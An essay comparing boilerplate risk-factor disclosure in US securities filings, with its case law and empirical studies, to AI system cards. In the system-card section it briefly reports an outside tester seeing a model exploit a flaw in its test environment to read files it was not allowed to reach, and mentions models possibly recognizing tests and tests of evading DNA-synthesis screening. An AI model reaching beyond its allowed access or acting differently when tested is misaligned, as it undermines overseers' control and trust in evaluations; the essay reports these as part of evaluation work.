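# Boilerplate risk-factor disclosure in securities filings as a precedent for AI system cards

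## What are risk factors and system cards, and why compare them?

Public companies in the United States must include risk factors in their securities filings, passages that each describe something that could harm the company or its investors. Critics complain that much of this text is boilerplate, wording so general or widely copied that it would fit many companies equally well, and that companies publish it mainly to protect themselves in court. Researchers have spent about two decades testing that complaint.

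Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish risk documents too. The most familiar is the system card, a report on a model's capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. System cards raise the same doubt as risk factors, but they are only a few years old, and the securities record is much longer. US officials have already looked to that record for ideas. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a chapter on AI accountability by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), offers EDGAR, the public database of company filings, as one model for giving people access to AI disclosures.

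### Risk factors in securities filings

Most US public companies must file an annual report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, explains that the SEC decides which topics a 10-K must cover and in what order, while the company writes it. The company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify that it is accurate and complete. SEC staff review filings and may send the company comments, but the SEC does not vouch for a filing's accuracy. An independent accountant audits the financial statements, but the audit opinion does not cover the risk factors.

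Risk factors have their own section of the 10-K, Item 1A. Companies generally list them in order of importance, and in practice describe the risks but not what they are doing about them. A bank, for example, may use a later section, where management discusses the year's results, to explain how it guards against a rise in interest rates. The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*, a guide for small firms, notes that "smaller reporting companies" may leave risk factors out of the 10-K.

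The other main place where risk factors appear is the prospectus, the document a company gives potential buyers when it offers securities for sale. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC rule on the content of risk factors, puts them near the front, after the summary or, if there is none, after the cover page or pricing information (text at FindLaw). It calls for the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in making a decision. The company must also explain how each risk affects it or its securities, and the rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company.

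Lawyers are heavily involved in drafting risk factors. Law firms send clients advice each year on what to add or revise, and White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* is a typical example. The readers include investors, the analysts who advise them, and SEC staff. If the share price later falls, plaintiffs' lawyers and judges also read the text to see what the company had warned about and when.

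### The rule from 1964 to 2005

The SEC first published guidance on risk factors in 1964. According to *SEC Risk-Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain & Are Certainly Troubling* (Ormsbee, Jensen and Goudreault, 2026), an article by lawyers who represent investors, the guidance advised companies selling speculative securities to describe the main risks in the prospectus in "short, concise paragraphs". Its five examples included a company having no operating history, no recent profits and no market for its shares.

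In a concept release, a document that asks for public comment before any rule is proposed, the SEC traced those examples to earlier enforcement proceedings. It had suspended companies' registration statements in those proceedings, partly because the companies had said too little about how speculative their business was, so the original problem was a shortage of warnings. The release, in the Federal Register (2016), is the fullest short history of the rule.

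In 1982 the SEC turned the guidance into a formal requirement for offerings, in what was then Item 503 of Regulation S-K. The requirement applied to companies mainly when they sold securities until 2005, when the SEC created Item 1A and extended the requirement to annual reports, and to quarterly reports where a risk had materially changed. Many companies had already been including risk factors in their annual reports voluntarily for years. The SEC suggested at the time that they may have wanted the benefit of two legal protections, a safe harbor that Congress enacted in 1995 and the courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine. Both can shield a company's forecasts if adequate warnings accompany them.

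The SEC consistently asked companies to keep risk factors concise and well organized, focus on the most significant dangers, and avoid boilerplate. But by 2016 the average company listed 22 risk factors over eight pages, according to one study that the SEC cited in the Federal Register. The SEC observed that companies often started from the risk factors of others in their industry and did not always tailor them. Its examples of generic risk factors included failure to compete successfully, general economic conditions, changes in regulation, and dependence on the management team.

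### System cards, safety frameworks and compliance reports

AI system cards descend from a 2019 proposal by the researcher Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues. They suggested that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a short "model card" giving its intended uses, its measured performance under different conditions and for different groups of people, and the data behind it. Three years later Meta published what it called system cards, reasoning that a product usually combines several models, so a description of one leaves out much of how the product behaves. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, notes that Meta's early example explained how Instagram ranks its feed.

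The term soon came to describe something more like a safety report. Samadi treats OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 as a central early case. In it, OpenAI described the model's hazards, reported that more than fifty experts had helped probe them, and conceded that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

None of this was compulsory, and NTIA found in 2024 that the documents varied widely in breadth and depth. For example, Meta gave a percentage breakdown of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but for LLaMA 2 it disclosed little more than that the data was a new mix from public sources. NTIA complained that such differences made it hard to compare models, and hard for readers to tell whether a developer had left something out to conceal it or because it did not know.

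Two other kinds of document are related to the system card. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023. In a framework compliance report, a developer describes how it applied its framework. Some developers publish these reports under their own policies, and California and the European Union have begun to require this kind of reporting by law.

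Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, shows what a current card contains. The two names refer to one model with different levels of safeguards. The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers the catastrophic risks named in Anthropic's safety framework, then hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, behavior when the model works as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, and performance on standard benchmarks.

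Its treatment of biological weapons illustrates its reasoning. Anthropic's framework sets a lower threshold for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a higher one for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considered notable. On a test of designing DNA to evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross the lower threshold and applied the matching safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time. It judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons to be low "but still not negligible". Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the higher threshold, based on further tests and the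 views of expert reviewers, who found, among other things, that the model rarely produced novel ideas.

A reader can follow this argument from test to threshold to safeguard to conclusion, and can object at any step. Outsiders do object, including the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the cards at length as they appear. In a section heading of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on the card for the next version, he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about how far the model can automate AI research (Mowshowitz, 2026).

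Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, a type of framework compliance report. A system card covers a new model and how it changes the existing assessment, while a risk report covers all of the company's models at a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misaligned AI as a chain of eight numbered claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. A limitations section then lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes.

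### Informing and defending

There are two accounts of why companies write such texts and what the texts accomplish. On the first, they inform investors, who learn something from Item 1A about that particular company that was not obvious before. On the second, companies write the warnings to defend themselves, so that they can point to them when something goes wrong.

Both accounts have support from people who know the practice well. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (Eth and Greer, 2024), written by two securities litigators, begins with the first account, that it is good practice to inform shareholders and the SEC requires it. The SEC's 2016 release in the Federal Register records both views. It cites academic studies that found risk factors informative despite their generic content, and reports a commenter's view that companies have little incentive to shorten the section as long as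 the safe harbor rewards cautionary language.

The two accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. The defense account concerns why a company writes a passage, and the information account concerns how the passage affects readers. A lawyer may add a paragraph about a company's dependence on a single supplier purely to head off a lawsuit, and investors still learn about the supplier. A manager who sincerely wants to be open may also write a page that informs nobody. When the SEC revised the rule in 2020, it summarized a comment that many companies write more than 15 pages of risk factors both to tell investors about important risks and to limit their legal exposure (Federal Register, 2020).

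If risk factors inform readers, their content should track real differences between companies, and readers should react to it, for example by trading. If companies write them defensively, the text should grow when lawsuits become more likely, and old warnings should tend to stay in, because a company gains little by deleting one and might lose a legal defense. Both patterns could appear in the same filings, so evidence for one account is not automatically evidence against the other.

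Some facts fit either account equally well. White & Case reports that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. A rapid increase in how much large companies depend on AI would produce a jump like that, but so would legal departments reading one another's filings and adding similar disclosures.

System cards raise much the same question, although the developer has more to defend against than shareholders' lawsuits. Regulators, customers and journalists also read the cards, and the developer may write with any of them in mind. Samadi argues that a card can tie public trust more closely to evidence or let it "drift into institutional self-description", depending on whether readers can see how the developer got from a test result to a conclusion.

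### Where the two kinds of document differ

Risk factors and system cards look alike, but whether a finding about risk factors also applies to system cards depends largely on who reads each document, who can sue over it, who checks it, and whether it mainly warns or reassures.

Investors read risk factors to decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and their decisions affect prices and trading volumes, so researchers can test the informing account with market data. People read system cards for more varied reasons, such as choosing a product, comparing safety methods or preparing legislation, and no single number measures what they learned.

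Investors can also sue. Facebook warned in its filings that improper access to user data could harm its business. Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data, and a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with their claim that Facebook had misleadingly presented the risk as hypothetical, as Ormsbee and colleagues recount. Readers of a system card have a less established way to sue, and how much legal exposure the cards create is less settled.

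Risk factors and system cards differ less in how they are checked than one might expect. Officers certify risk factors and the SEC may review them, but no auditor tests whether they are right. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card in-house but brought in outside testers for some, whereas companies do not ordinarily publish an outsider's tests of their risk factors. The terms of such outside work matter a good deal, because the developer may have a chance to change how the outsider's judgment is worded. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the nonprofit evaluator METR worked unpaid, with access to the model and some information from the company. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final wording, according to METR (2026).

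The last difference, and perhaps the most important, is that a risk factor is meant to warn, while a system card accompanies a product that the developer has decided to release. A company that lists too many dangers usually suffers little for it, so boilerplate in Item 1A is mostly surplus warnings. A card's main conclusions tend to be that the risk is acceptable, so its boilerplate could be a reassurance vague enough to fit any model, and a reader who relied on it would think the model safer than it is. The cards do contain warnings. In the September card, Anthropic repeated the less favorable judgment of its August risk report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" rather than "very low". It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Passages like these can appear a page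 away from a general assurance, so readers have to judge passage by passage whether a card informs them or defends the developer.

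## How does a warning protect the company that gives it?

Shareholders who lose money after bad news often sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraud in buying and selling securities. A warning can help the company defeat such a suit, but it mainly protects forecasts and does little to protect statements about the present. In some courts, shareholders can sue over the warning itself.

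### What shareholders must prove

The plaintiffs have to establish six things, as listed in the Ninth Circuit's *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc* (2026), a ruling in a suit against a maker of collectible figurines:

- a material misrepresentation or omission
- scienter, meaning intent to mislead investors or deliberate recklessness about an obvious danger of misleading them
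- a connection between the misrepresentation and the purchase or sale of a security
- reliance on the misrepresentation
- economic loss
- loss causation, meaning that the misrepresentation caused the loss

The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Each regional appeals court binds only the trial courts in its own region, so the law on warnings can differ between regions until the Supreme Court settles it.

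Much of the argument happens early, when the company asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA) made this stage harder for plaintiffs than it is in most lawsuits. They must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give facts that support a strong inference of scienter.

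The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that a company's failure to disclose something supports a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. Companies can therefore limit their exposure to these claims by saying less. But Item 105 requires most companies to discuss their material risks, and that discussion can mislead investors if it leaves something out.

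### The 1995 safe harbor

The PSLRA also created the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, these include projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives, statements of future economic performance, and the assumptions behind any of them. In a private lawsuit, a company is not liable for such a statement if any one of three conditions holds:

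- The company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with meaningful cautionary statements, which identify important factors that could make the actual results differ materially.
- The statement was immaterial.
- The plaintiffs fail to prove actual knowledge. For a company's statement, they must show that an executive officer made or approved it knowing that it was false or misleading.

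Because the conditions are alternatives, a company can escape liability for a bad forecast even if it warned nobody. Recklessness is enough for scienter in an ordinary fraud claim, but a plaintiff challenging a forecast must prove actual knowledge. In September 2022, Funko's chief financial officer told investors that the company would need more distribution capacity sometime in its five-year plan, but not in the next 12 months or so. Shareholders alleged that Funko's new warehouse was already far beyond capacity, and the company rented outside space two weeks later. The Ninth Circuit still held that the safe harbor covered the prediction, because the complaint lacked facts showing that the officer knew it was wrong.

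As the statute is worded, good enough warnings protect a company from liability for a forecast, whatever its executives privately believed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must consider any warnings the company cites that the parties do not materially dispute, so the company may win before anyone examines its internal emails.

Risk factors can also protect what executives say aloud. On a call with analysts, an executive can state that a forecast is forward-looking and that results might differ materially, then refer listeners to a written document that contains the warnings. That document must be readily available, and any document on file with the SEC qualifies, so one Item 1A section can help protect many spoken forecasts.

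Under current law, before any of the changes proposed in 2026, the safe harbor does not cover forecasts in an initial public offering, in a tender offer (a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders), or in financial statements prepared under standard accounting principles. Issuers of penny stock cannot use it, and neither can companies with certain convictions or antifraud orders in the previous three years. It applies only to private suits, so it gives no defense against the SEC.

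Claims over offering documents often arise under a different law, the Securities Act of 1933. Its parallel safe harbor, in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, also excludes IPOs, so companies don't get the protection when they are newest to public investors.

### The bespeaks caution doctrine

The older doctrine fills part of this gap. A forecast is not misleading under this doctrine if the company gave adequate warnings with it, since a reasonable investor would read the two together. Because judges created the doctrine, the statute's exclusions do not limit it, and a company going public can still invoke it.

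The doctrine requires cautionary language to relate specifically to the risk in question, according to *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a June 2026 survey by the law firm Katten. The doctrine also has no equivalent of the actual-knowledge condition, so a company in an IPO depends much more on the quality of its warnings than one making the same forecast a year later. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), by the law firm Venable, cautions more generally that the available defenses "are not always interchangeable".

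### One forecast and three warnings

Suppose a company sells electric bicycles and buys all its batteries from one supplier. It forecasts sales of $500 million for the coming year and labels the figure as forward-looking. The supplier fails, sales reach only $350 million, the share price falls, and shareholders sue over the forecast.

In one version, the company warned only that supplier problems could harm its business. Almost any manufacturer could say that, so a court applying the usual rule would not consider it a meaningful cautionary statement. The company would lose that easier defense, but it would probably still win if its executives had believed the forecast, because the shareholders could not prove that the executives knew it was false. If the forecast had been part of an IPO, the company could not use this second defense, and the warning would probably fail under the bespeaks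 caution doctrine too.

Now suppose the company had warned that it bought every battery from one supplier, had no agreement with another, and would need about nine months to replace that supplier. Because this warning identifies the factor that later ruined the forecast, the safe harbor would very likely apply, and the judge could dismiss the claim without considering what the executives thought. In an IPO, the bespeaks caution doctrine should produce the same result.

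It is less clear how closely a warning must match the risk that materializes. In *Asher v. Baxter*, an appeals court held that plaintiffs were entitled to discovery (access to the company's evidence) on whether its warnings were adequate, unless those warnings had identified the risk that materialized. Some commentators expected the ruling to ruin the safe harbor, but a 2007 article from the law firm Paul Weiss found that it had not.

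In the last version, the company gives the same detailed warning, but the supplier shut down three weeks before the filing and the executives knew. The forecast now assumes batteries that the company cannot get, so the shareholders can plausibly allege actual knowledge. The company will also have trouble relying on its warning, because the warning described as a possibility something that had already happened. In some courts the shareholders could also sue over the warning itself, by arguing that "if our supplier were to fail" implies that the supplier is still operating. The company would have done better to write that the supplier had failed, that the company had not found a replacement, and that sales could suffer.

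### How specific a warning must be

The leading statement against boilerplate comes from *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), decided by the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. According to Katten, the court required defendants to show that their cautionary language "was not boilerplate and conveyed substantive information". Researchers have separately studied how strictly judges apply that test in practice.

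In *Baxter v. MongoDB* (April 2026), a New York trial court found a company's warnings sufficient. Shareholders of MongoDB, which sells database software, claimed that it had not adequately disclosed how a new pricing model would slow the growth of its main product, Atlas. MongoDB had warned that customers might use Atlas more slowly than it expected, and had disclosed that some customers had already decided not to renew. The judge dismissed the case, finding that these warnings gave substantive information about MongoDB in particular.

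Even a specific warning may not be enough if it leaves out the size of the problem. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, had told investors that its profit margins would fall as it sold more sensors for driver-assistance systems and fewer for driverless cars. In February 2026 another judge in the same court let a claim against Hesai go forward because the company had not said how far apart the two margins already were, which allegedly left investors unable to tell how much the shift would hurt.

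However, a more precise warning can also hurt the company that gives it. In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), the same court observed that the law does not demand "maximum specificity" and illustrated the danger with an example from an earlier case. A company that warns of a possible rise in input prices implies nothing about last quarter's prices, but if it warns that the price of its main input may rise above $5, investors could reasonably conclude that the price is now below $5. Specific warnings therefore protect a forecast better, but they can also imply more about the present, and if that implication is false, the company may be worse off for having been specific.

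### Risks that have already happened

The *SolarWinds* court described successful claims based on the wording of a risk factor as "relatively uncommon". The best-known ones come from the Ninth Circuit and build on *Berson v. Applied Signal Technology* (2008), where the court reasoned that a company can mislead investors by speaking only of unrealized risks when some of them have already occurred.

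The next major case concerned Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2018 Google's staff discovered a bug in the social network Google+ that had exposed the profile data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers since 2015, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit revives Alphabet securities fraud lawsuit*. Alphabet had warned in its last annual report that privacy concerns could harm its reputation and results. In two quarterly reports that year it repeated the warning and said its risk factors had not materially changed. Google's legal and policy staff had predicted internally that the bug would draw regulators' immediate attention. The appeals court held in 2021 that the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the warnings were misleading.

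The Ninth Circuit took the idea further in the Cambridge Analytica case, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The opinion describes how an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on more than 30 million Facebook users, although only about 250,000 had taken it, and shared data with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook employees flagged the firm in September 2015, well over a year before the company's February 2017 annual report warned that improper access "could" do harm. After the full story came out in March 2018, Facebook's shares lost nearly 18% of their value in a week, or more than $100 billion.

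Facebook argued that it had not known of any harm to its business when it filed the report. The majority considered this irrelevant because the misuse had already occurred, even if nobody yet knew how much damage would follow, and a reasonable investor would have thought the misuse was only hypothetical. The court also refused to apply the safe harbor, because Facebook had made broad statements about cyberattacks and imperfect security without meaningfully acknowledging the improper access it knew about.

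Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the warning as being about the harm to Facebook's business that might follow if the public or regulators learned of improper access. On that reading, Facebook had never implied that its data was safe, and the shareholders had not alleged that it knew its business was already suffering. He distinguished the Alphabet case, in which the company's staff had predicted the consequences in writing. He also pointed out that *The Guardian* had reported much of the story in December 2015. The majority answered that Facebook had not confirmed any wrongdoing by the time it filed, and that it had denied finding any the following month.

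I find neither reading absurd. They differ on whether the company warned about the event or about the harm that might follow from it.

### The law since the Supreme Court's dismissal

Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court. Its petition, summarized in the Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), described a three-way split among the appeals courts:

| Appeals court | When must a company disclose that a risk has already materialized? |
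|---|---|
| Sixth Circuit | It need not do so |
| First, Second, Third, Fifth, Tenth and D.C. Circuits | When it knows that the event will harm the business |
| Ninth Circuit | Even when it knows of no threat to the business |

Facebook wrote this account to persuade the justices that the Ninth Circuit was an outlier. Institutional investors managing more than $5 trillion filed a brief on the other side, as reported in *Facebook Seeks Supreme Court Review of Item 105 Risk Factor Disclosures* (2024). The justices heard argument on November 6, 2024, and 16 days later dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning they should not have taken it. The Supreme Court's two-sentence decision, *Facebook, Inc., et al. v. Amalgamated Bank, et al* (2024), gives no reasons. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place and let the class action proceed, as the legal commentator Ronald Mann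 explained in *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*.

The appeals courts still disagree. In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighboring states, dismissed a suit against Alliance Data Systems. The company had warned that losing any of its ten largest clients would significantly affect revenue, but had not said that some of its clients were considering leaving. Ervine's *A Disclaimer for Your Risk Factors* (2026), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, reports the court's holding that a reasonable investor should not infer anything about the present from such warnings. *Sixth Circuit Clarifies When ‘Half Truths’ Are Actionable* (2026) reports that the court also held that a statement is not a misleading half-truth if the statement and the omitted fact are at different "levels of generality".

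The courts in the middle group ask how certain the harm was. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which generally sides with business, several of them ask whether the past incident was "virtually certain" to cause the harm the company warned about. The law firm Cadwalader reports that the First Circuit has compared an ordinary risk to a ditch and a near-certain financial disaster to the Grand Canyon, and that it requires a company to describe a risk as active or imminent only when disaster is nearly certain.

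The Second Circuit has reached different results on similar facts. In 2025 it allowed a claim to proceed against the exercise-bike maker Peloton, which had warned that excess inventory might lead to discounts, because shareholders plausibly alleged that Peloton already had excess inventory, was discounting it, and had lost revenue. But in *Diaz v. Gap*, where the clothing company had repeated a generic warning about misjudging demand, the court refused to adopt a rule that a warning becomes actionable whenever the risk materializes, the National Law Review reports.

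The Ninth Circuit reaffirmed its approach in *Funko* in February 2026. Funko had warned that it could accumulate excess inventory, citing a $16.8 million write-down in 2019 as an example. According to the complaint, by mid-2022 its new Arizona warehouse was full, hundreds of shipping containers of unsorted stock sat in the parking lot, and workers were making up to 120 searches a day for lost products. When investors learned of the problems that November, the share price fell 59% in a day. The court reasoned that a warning about a future risk implies that the risk has not yet occurred. That implication concerns the present, so the safe harbor does not cover it. The 2019 example hurt Funko's case because it suggested that nothing similar was happening at the time of the warning.

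Another of Funko's warnings survived a legal challenge. In August 2022, the company told investors that it was postponing a software upgrade to 2023 and that "further delays" could harm the business. The warning was not false, because Funko had disclosed the existing delay and no further one had yet occurred.

The ruling does not make companies liable for every outdated warning, because plaintiffs must still prove scienter. A company whose executives did not know of a problem has a defense. Business groups still objected. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) questioned how an omission could turn a forward-looking warning into a statement of present fact, and SIFMA's *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko* (2026) records the securities industry's brief supporting a rehearing. The court denied the rehearing in September and added a passage in which it called the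 falsity even clearer than in the Alphabet and Facebook cases.

Shareholders of the bicycle company that hid its supplier's failure could therefore probably sue over the warning in the Ninth Circuit. They could probably do so in the middle group too, because losing the only source of batteries is close to certain to hurt sales. In the Sixth Circuit, they would have to base their suit on the forecast instead.

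### Are risk factors opinions?

Michael Kahn, a Gibson Dunn partner who helped represent Facebook in the Ninth Circuit, argues that courts should resolve the uncertainty by treating risk factors as statements of opinion, because deciding what threatens a business is a matter of judgment. *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) summarizes his argument.

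In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion in a registration statement, the document a company files to offer securities, can create liability. If that test applied to risk factors, plaintiffs would have to show that the company did not genuinely believe in the risk, that the warning contained a false statement of fact, or that the warning was misleading because the company omitted facts about the basis for its opinion. Companies usually do believe in the risks they list, so many claims would fail. The Court also accepted that reasonable investors do not expect every fact known to a company to support its opinion, and it told the lower court to read the opinion alongside any cautionary language, as Akin Gump's *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements* explains.

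Companies can act before courts agree. Gibson Dunn's *Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026) recommends starting the risk factors with a paragraph stating that the section reflects the company's beliefs about the future, and that any past events it mentions are only examples and do not indicate whether a risk has already occurred.

But *Omnicare* also gives plaintiffs an argument in the very cases that prompted the proposal. Haynes Boone's *Omnicare* (2015) lists the omission of specific material facts as a separate basis for liability, even when the speaker is sincere. A company may honestly believe that losing its supplier could hurt sales, but if it gives that warning without disclosing that it knows the supplier has already closed, it omits the fact investors would most want in judging the opinion. If a court also accepts the Ninth Circuit's view that the warning implies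 the supplier is still operating, the opinion contains a false statement of fact as well.

Another weakness of the suggested paragraph is that any company could use it unchanged. Ervine recommends it partly because it is "universally applicable", but courts that discount boilerplate warnings have little reason to give more weight to a boilerplate disclaimer. The paragraph might help most where a warning is vague and the omitted event is minor. Ervine still advises companies to be careful about describing risks as hypothetical, because shareholders will keep suing over such wording and a company that uses it may lose the safe harbor.

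## Do investors learn anything from risk factors?

Most studies find that investors learn something from risk factors, although the measured effects are usually small. Later studies find that investors learn more from the warnings a company has just added or removed than from the section as a whole.

### Riskier companies write more

*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) was one of the first large tests of Item 1A. It covered 9,076 annual reports for fiscal years 2005 to 2008, the first four years of the requirement. The researchers used software to count the words in each risk-factor section and how often more than 300 risk-related terms appeared. The average section had 4,902 words, about a tenth of the 10-K, and used those terms 293 times.

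These counts vary with companies' circumstances, as they would do very little if companies all copied the same warnings. The researchers compared the counts with thirteen measures of each company's condition before it filed, allowing for differences between industries and years, and found that nine were associated with the counts. Companies with more debt, lower profits and more volatile share prices used more risk terms. The estimates imply that a company at the 75th percentile of volatility used roughly 15% more risk terms than an otherwise similar company at the 25th.

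The risks that companies discussed also tended to match the risks they faced. Campbell and colleagues sorted the terms into five categories: financial, tax, litigation, other company-specific and other economy-wide risks. For each category they chose one measure that ought to predict it, and each measure was most strongly linked to its own category. The match was much closer for some risks than for others. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of debt raises the share of financial terms by about four percentage points, on an average of 13%. The same move in beta, a measure of how strongly a stock moves with the market, raises the share of economy-wide terms by less than one point, on an average of 36%.

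The researchers concluded that risk factors "are not boilerplate", but word counts alone can't establish that. A section with one frank paragraph about a company's debts and twenty copied paragraphs about everything else would still contribute to these results. In their own model, the previous year's text and facts already known about the company explained about 80% of the variation in the amount of risk-factor text. They also conceded that critics who want more specific warnings may be right, since investors might learn more from a better section.

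### How share prices respond

Investors may learn nothing new from an accurate warning, so Campbell and colleagues looked at how the market treated companies that wrote more about their risks than their circumstances would predict. The table compares a company that used 396 risk terms (the 75th percentile) with one that used 151 (the 25th).

| Measure | What it captures | Difference for the company with more risk terms |
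|---|---|---|
| Beta, next 250 trading days | How strongly the share moves with the market | 2.5% higher |
| Volatility, next 250 trading days | Daily price swings that market movements do not explain | 1.9% higher |
| Bid-ask spread, next 250 trading days | The gap between buying and selling prices, which widens when traders fear that others know more | 2.7% lower |
| Abnormal return, three days around filing | The price change beyond what market movements predict | 0.68 percentage points lower |

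Investors apparently saw companies with more warnings as riskier and marked down their shares. After allowing for the higher risk, the researchers also found a narrower bid-ask spread, which suggests that the warnings reduced the information gap between well-informed and poorly informed traders.

None of these effects is large. A beta of 0.92, about the sample average, would rise to 0.94. A typical company in the sample was worth around $640 million, so the fall in its value at filing is a little over $4 million.

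The researchers also split the terms by type. Economy-wide terms were associated with a higher beta but not with higher company-specific volatility. Company-specific terms were associated with higher company-specific volatility but not with a higher beta, although that result was only borderline significant. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a neat pattern.

The main weakness is timing. Over 250 trading days, about a year, companies, analysts and journalists publish a great deal of other news, and the risk factors may only have come before the news that moved the shares. The three-day test was meant to deal with this problem, but the whole 10-K is published at once, so investors could have been reacting to the financial statements or management's discussion of the year rather than Item 1A. The researchers controlled for earnings surprises, revised analyst forecasts and the length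 of the other sections, but length is a crude measure of what those sections told investors.

In *Textual risk disclosures and investors' risk perceptions*, Kravet and Muslu (2013) studied changes in how much companies wrote about risk. They counted sentences throughout the 10-K that contained any of 20 risk-related keywords, which they chose by reading 100 random annual reports. The filings covered years before and after the SEC created Item 1A. When a company added risk sentences, its share price tended to become more volatile, trading volume rose, and the spread among analysts' forecasts became less stable.

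Added risk language therefore seems to raise the risk that investors perceive, on average. But because Kravet and Muslu counted sentences across the whole filing, their result can't be attributed to Item 1A alone. A company whose business is getting worse would also tend to write more about risk and have a more volatile share price, even if nobody read the filing.

### How lenders respond

Lenders have their own reasons to read risk factors, and the prices of credit default swaps reflect how worried they are about default. A swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults.

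Chiu, Guan and Kim (2017), in *The Effect of Risk Factor Disclosures on the Pricing of Credit Default Swaps*, tracked swap spreads for 535 companies from 2003 to 2007. Their 7,504 quarterly observations are split about equally before and after each company's first compulsory risk-factor section. After controlling for profits, debt, credit ratings and other influences, they found that spreads were 8.7% lower after the section first appeared. A second test, based on quarterly changes, gave 17.5%. That figure is harder to interpret because the test marks every later quarter as "after the rule", not just the first, so the figure does not measure a single drop.

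Adding a risk-factor section made insurance on a company's debt cheaper. But Chiu and colleagues found that when a company lengthened its section or added risk terms, its spread, the price of that insurance, tended to rise.

They explain this with a theory that Duffie and Lando published in 2001. The seller of a credit default swap charges for the chance that the company will default, and also for uncertainty about how close it is to default, because its accounts give an imperfect view of its assets. A risk-factor section can lower the charge for uncertainty while raising the charge for the chance of default.

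When sellers of default insurance learn something from a company's risk factors, their price can fall or rise. Suppose insuring $100 of the company's debt costs $1.00 a year, of which 80 cents pays for the chance of default and 20 cents for the seller's uncertainty. The company publishes its first risk-factor section, which mostly confirms what sellers suspected, so the uncertainty part falls to 10 cents and the price to 90 cents. A year later, the company adds a warning that a large loan is coming due and may be hard to refinance. Sellers now want 88 cents for the chance of default and only 8 cents for uncertainty, so the price rises to 96 cents.

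The conflict with the share-price results is smaller than it looks. The 8.7% fall comes from comparing companies with a section to the same companies without one, whereas Campbell and colleagues compared longer sections with shorter ones. In both markets, studies of additional warnings find that investors see more risk. The narrower bid-ask spread is also roughly the share-market counterpart of the lower payment for uncertainty.

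Lenders can receive no more than the promised interest and principal, so they care mostly about bad outcomes, while shareholders also gain from good ones. The two groups may also care about different warnings. Swap spreads rose when companies added terms about financial and company-specific risks, whereas in the share market, economy-wide terms went with a higher beta.

Nearly every company had to start publishing the section within about a year, so anything else that made credit cheaper at that time could produce the same result. The researchers ran several checks:

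- They matched the US companies with similar Canadian ones that the rule did not affect, and found that US spreads fell relative to Canadian spreads.
- They pretended that the rule had started in 2004, and found no effect.
- They looked only at the three days around each filing, and still found a fall.
- They separated first sections from later ones, and found that the first had about five times the effect.

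The effect was also larger for companies that had more lines of business or whose earnings analysts disagreed about more, as you would expect if the section reduced uncertainty. I think this is the best evidence that Item 1A itself informed somebody, because the SEC, rather than the company, mostly decided when the section would appear.

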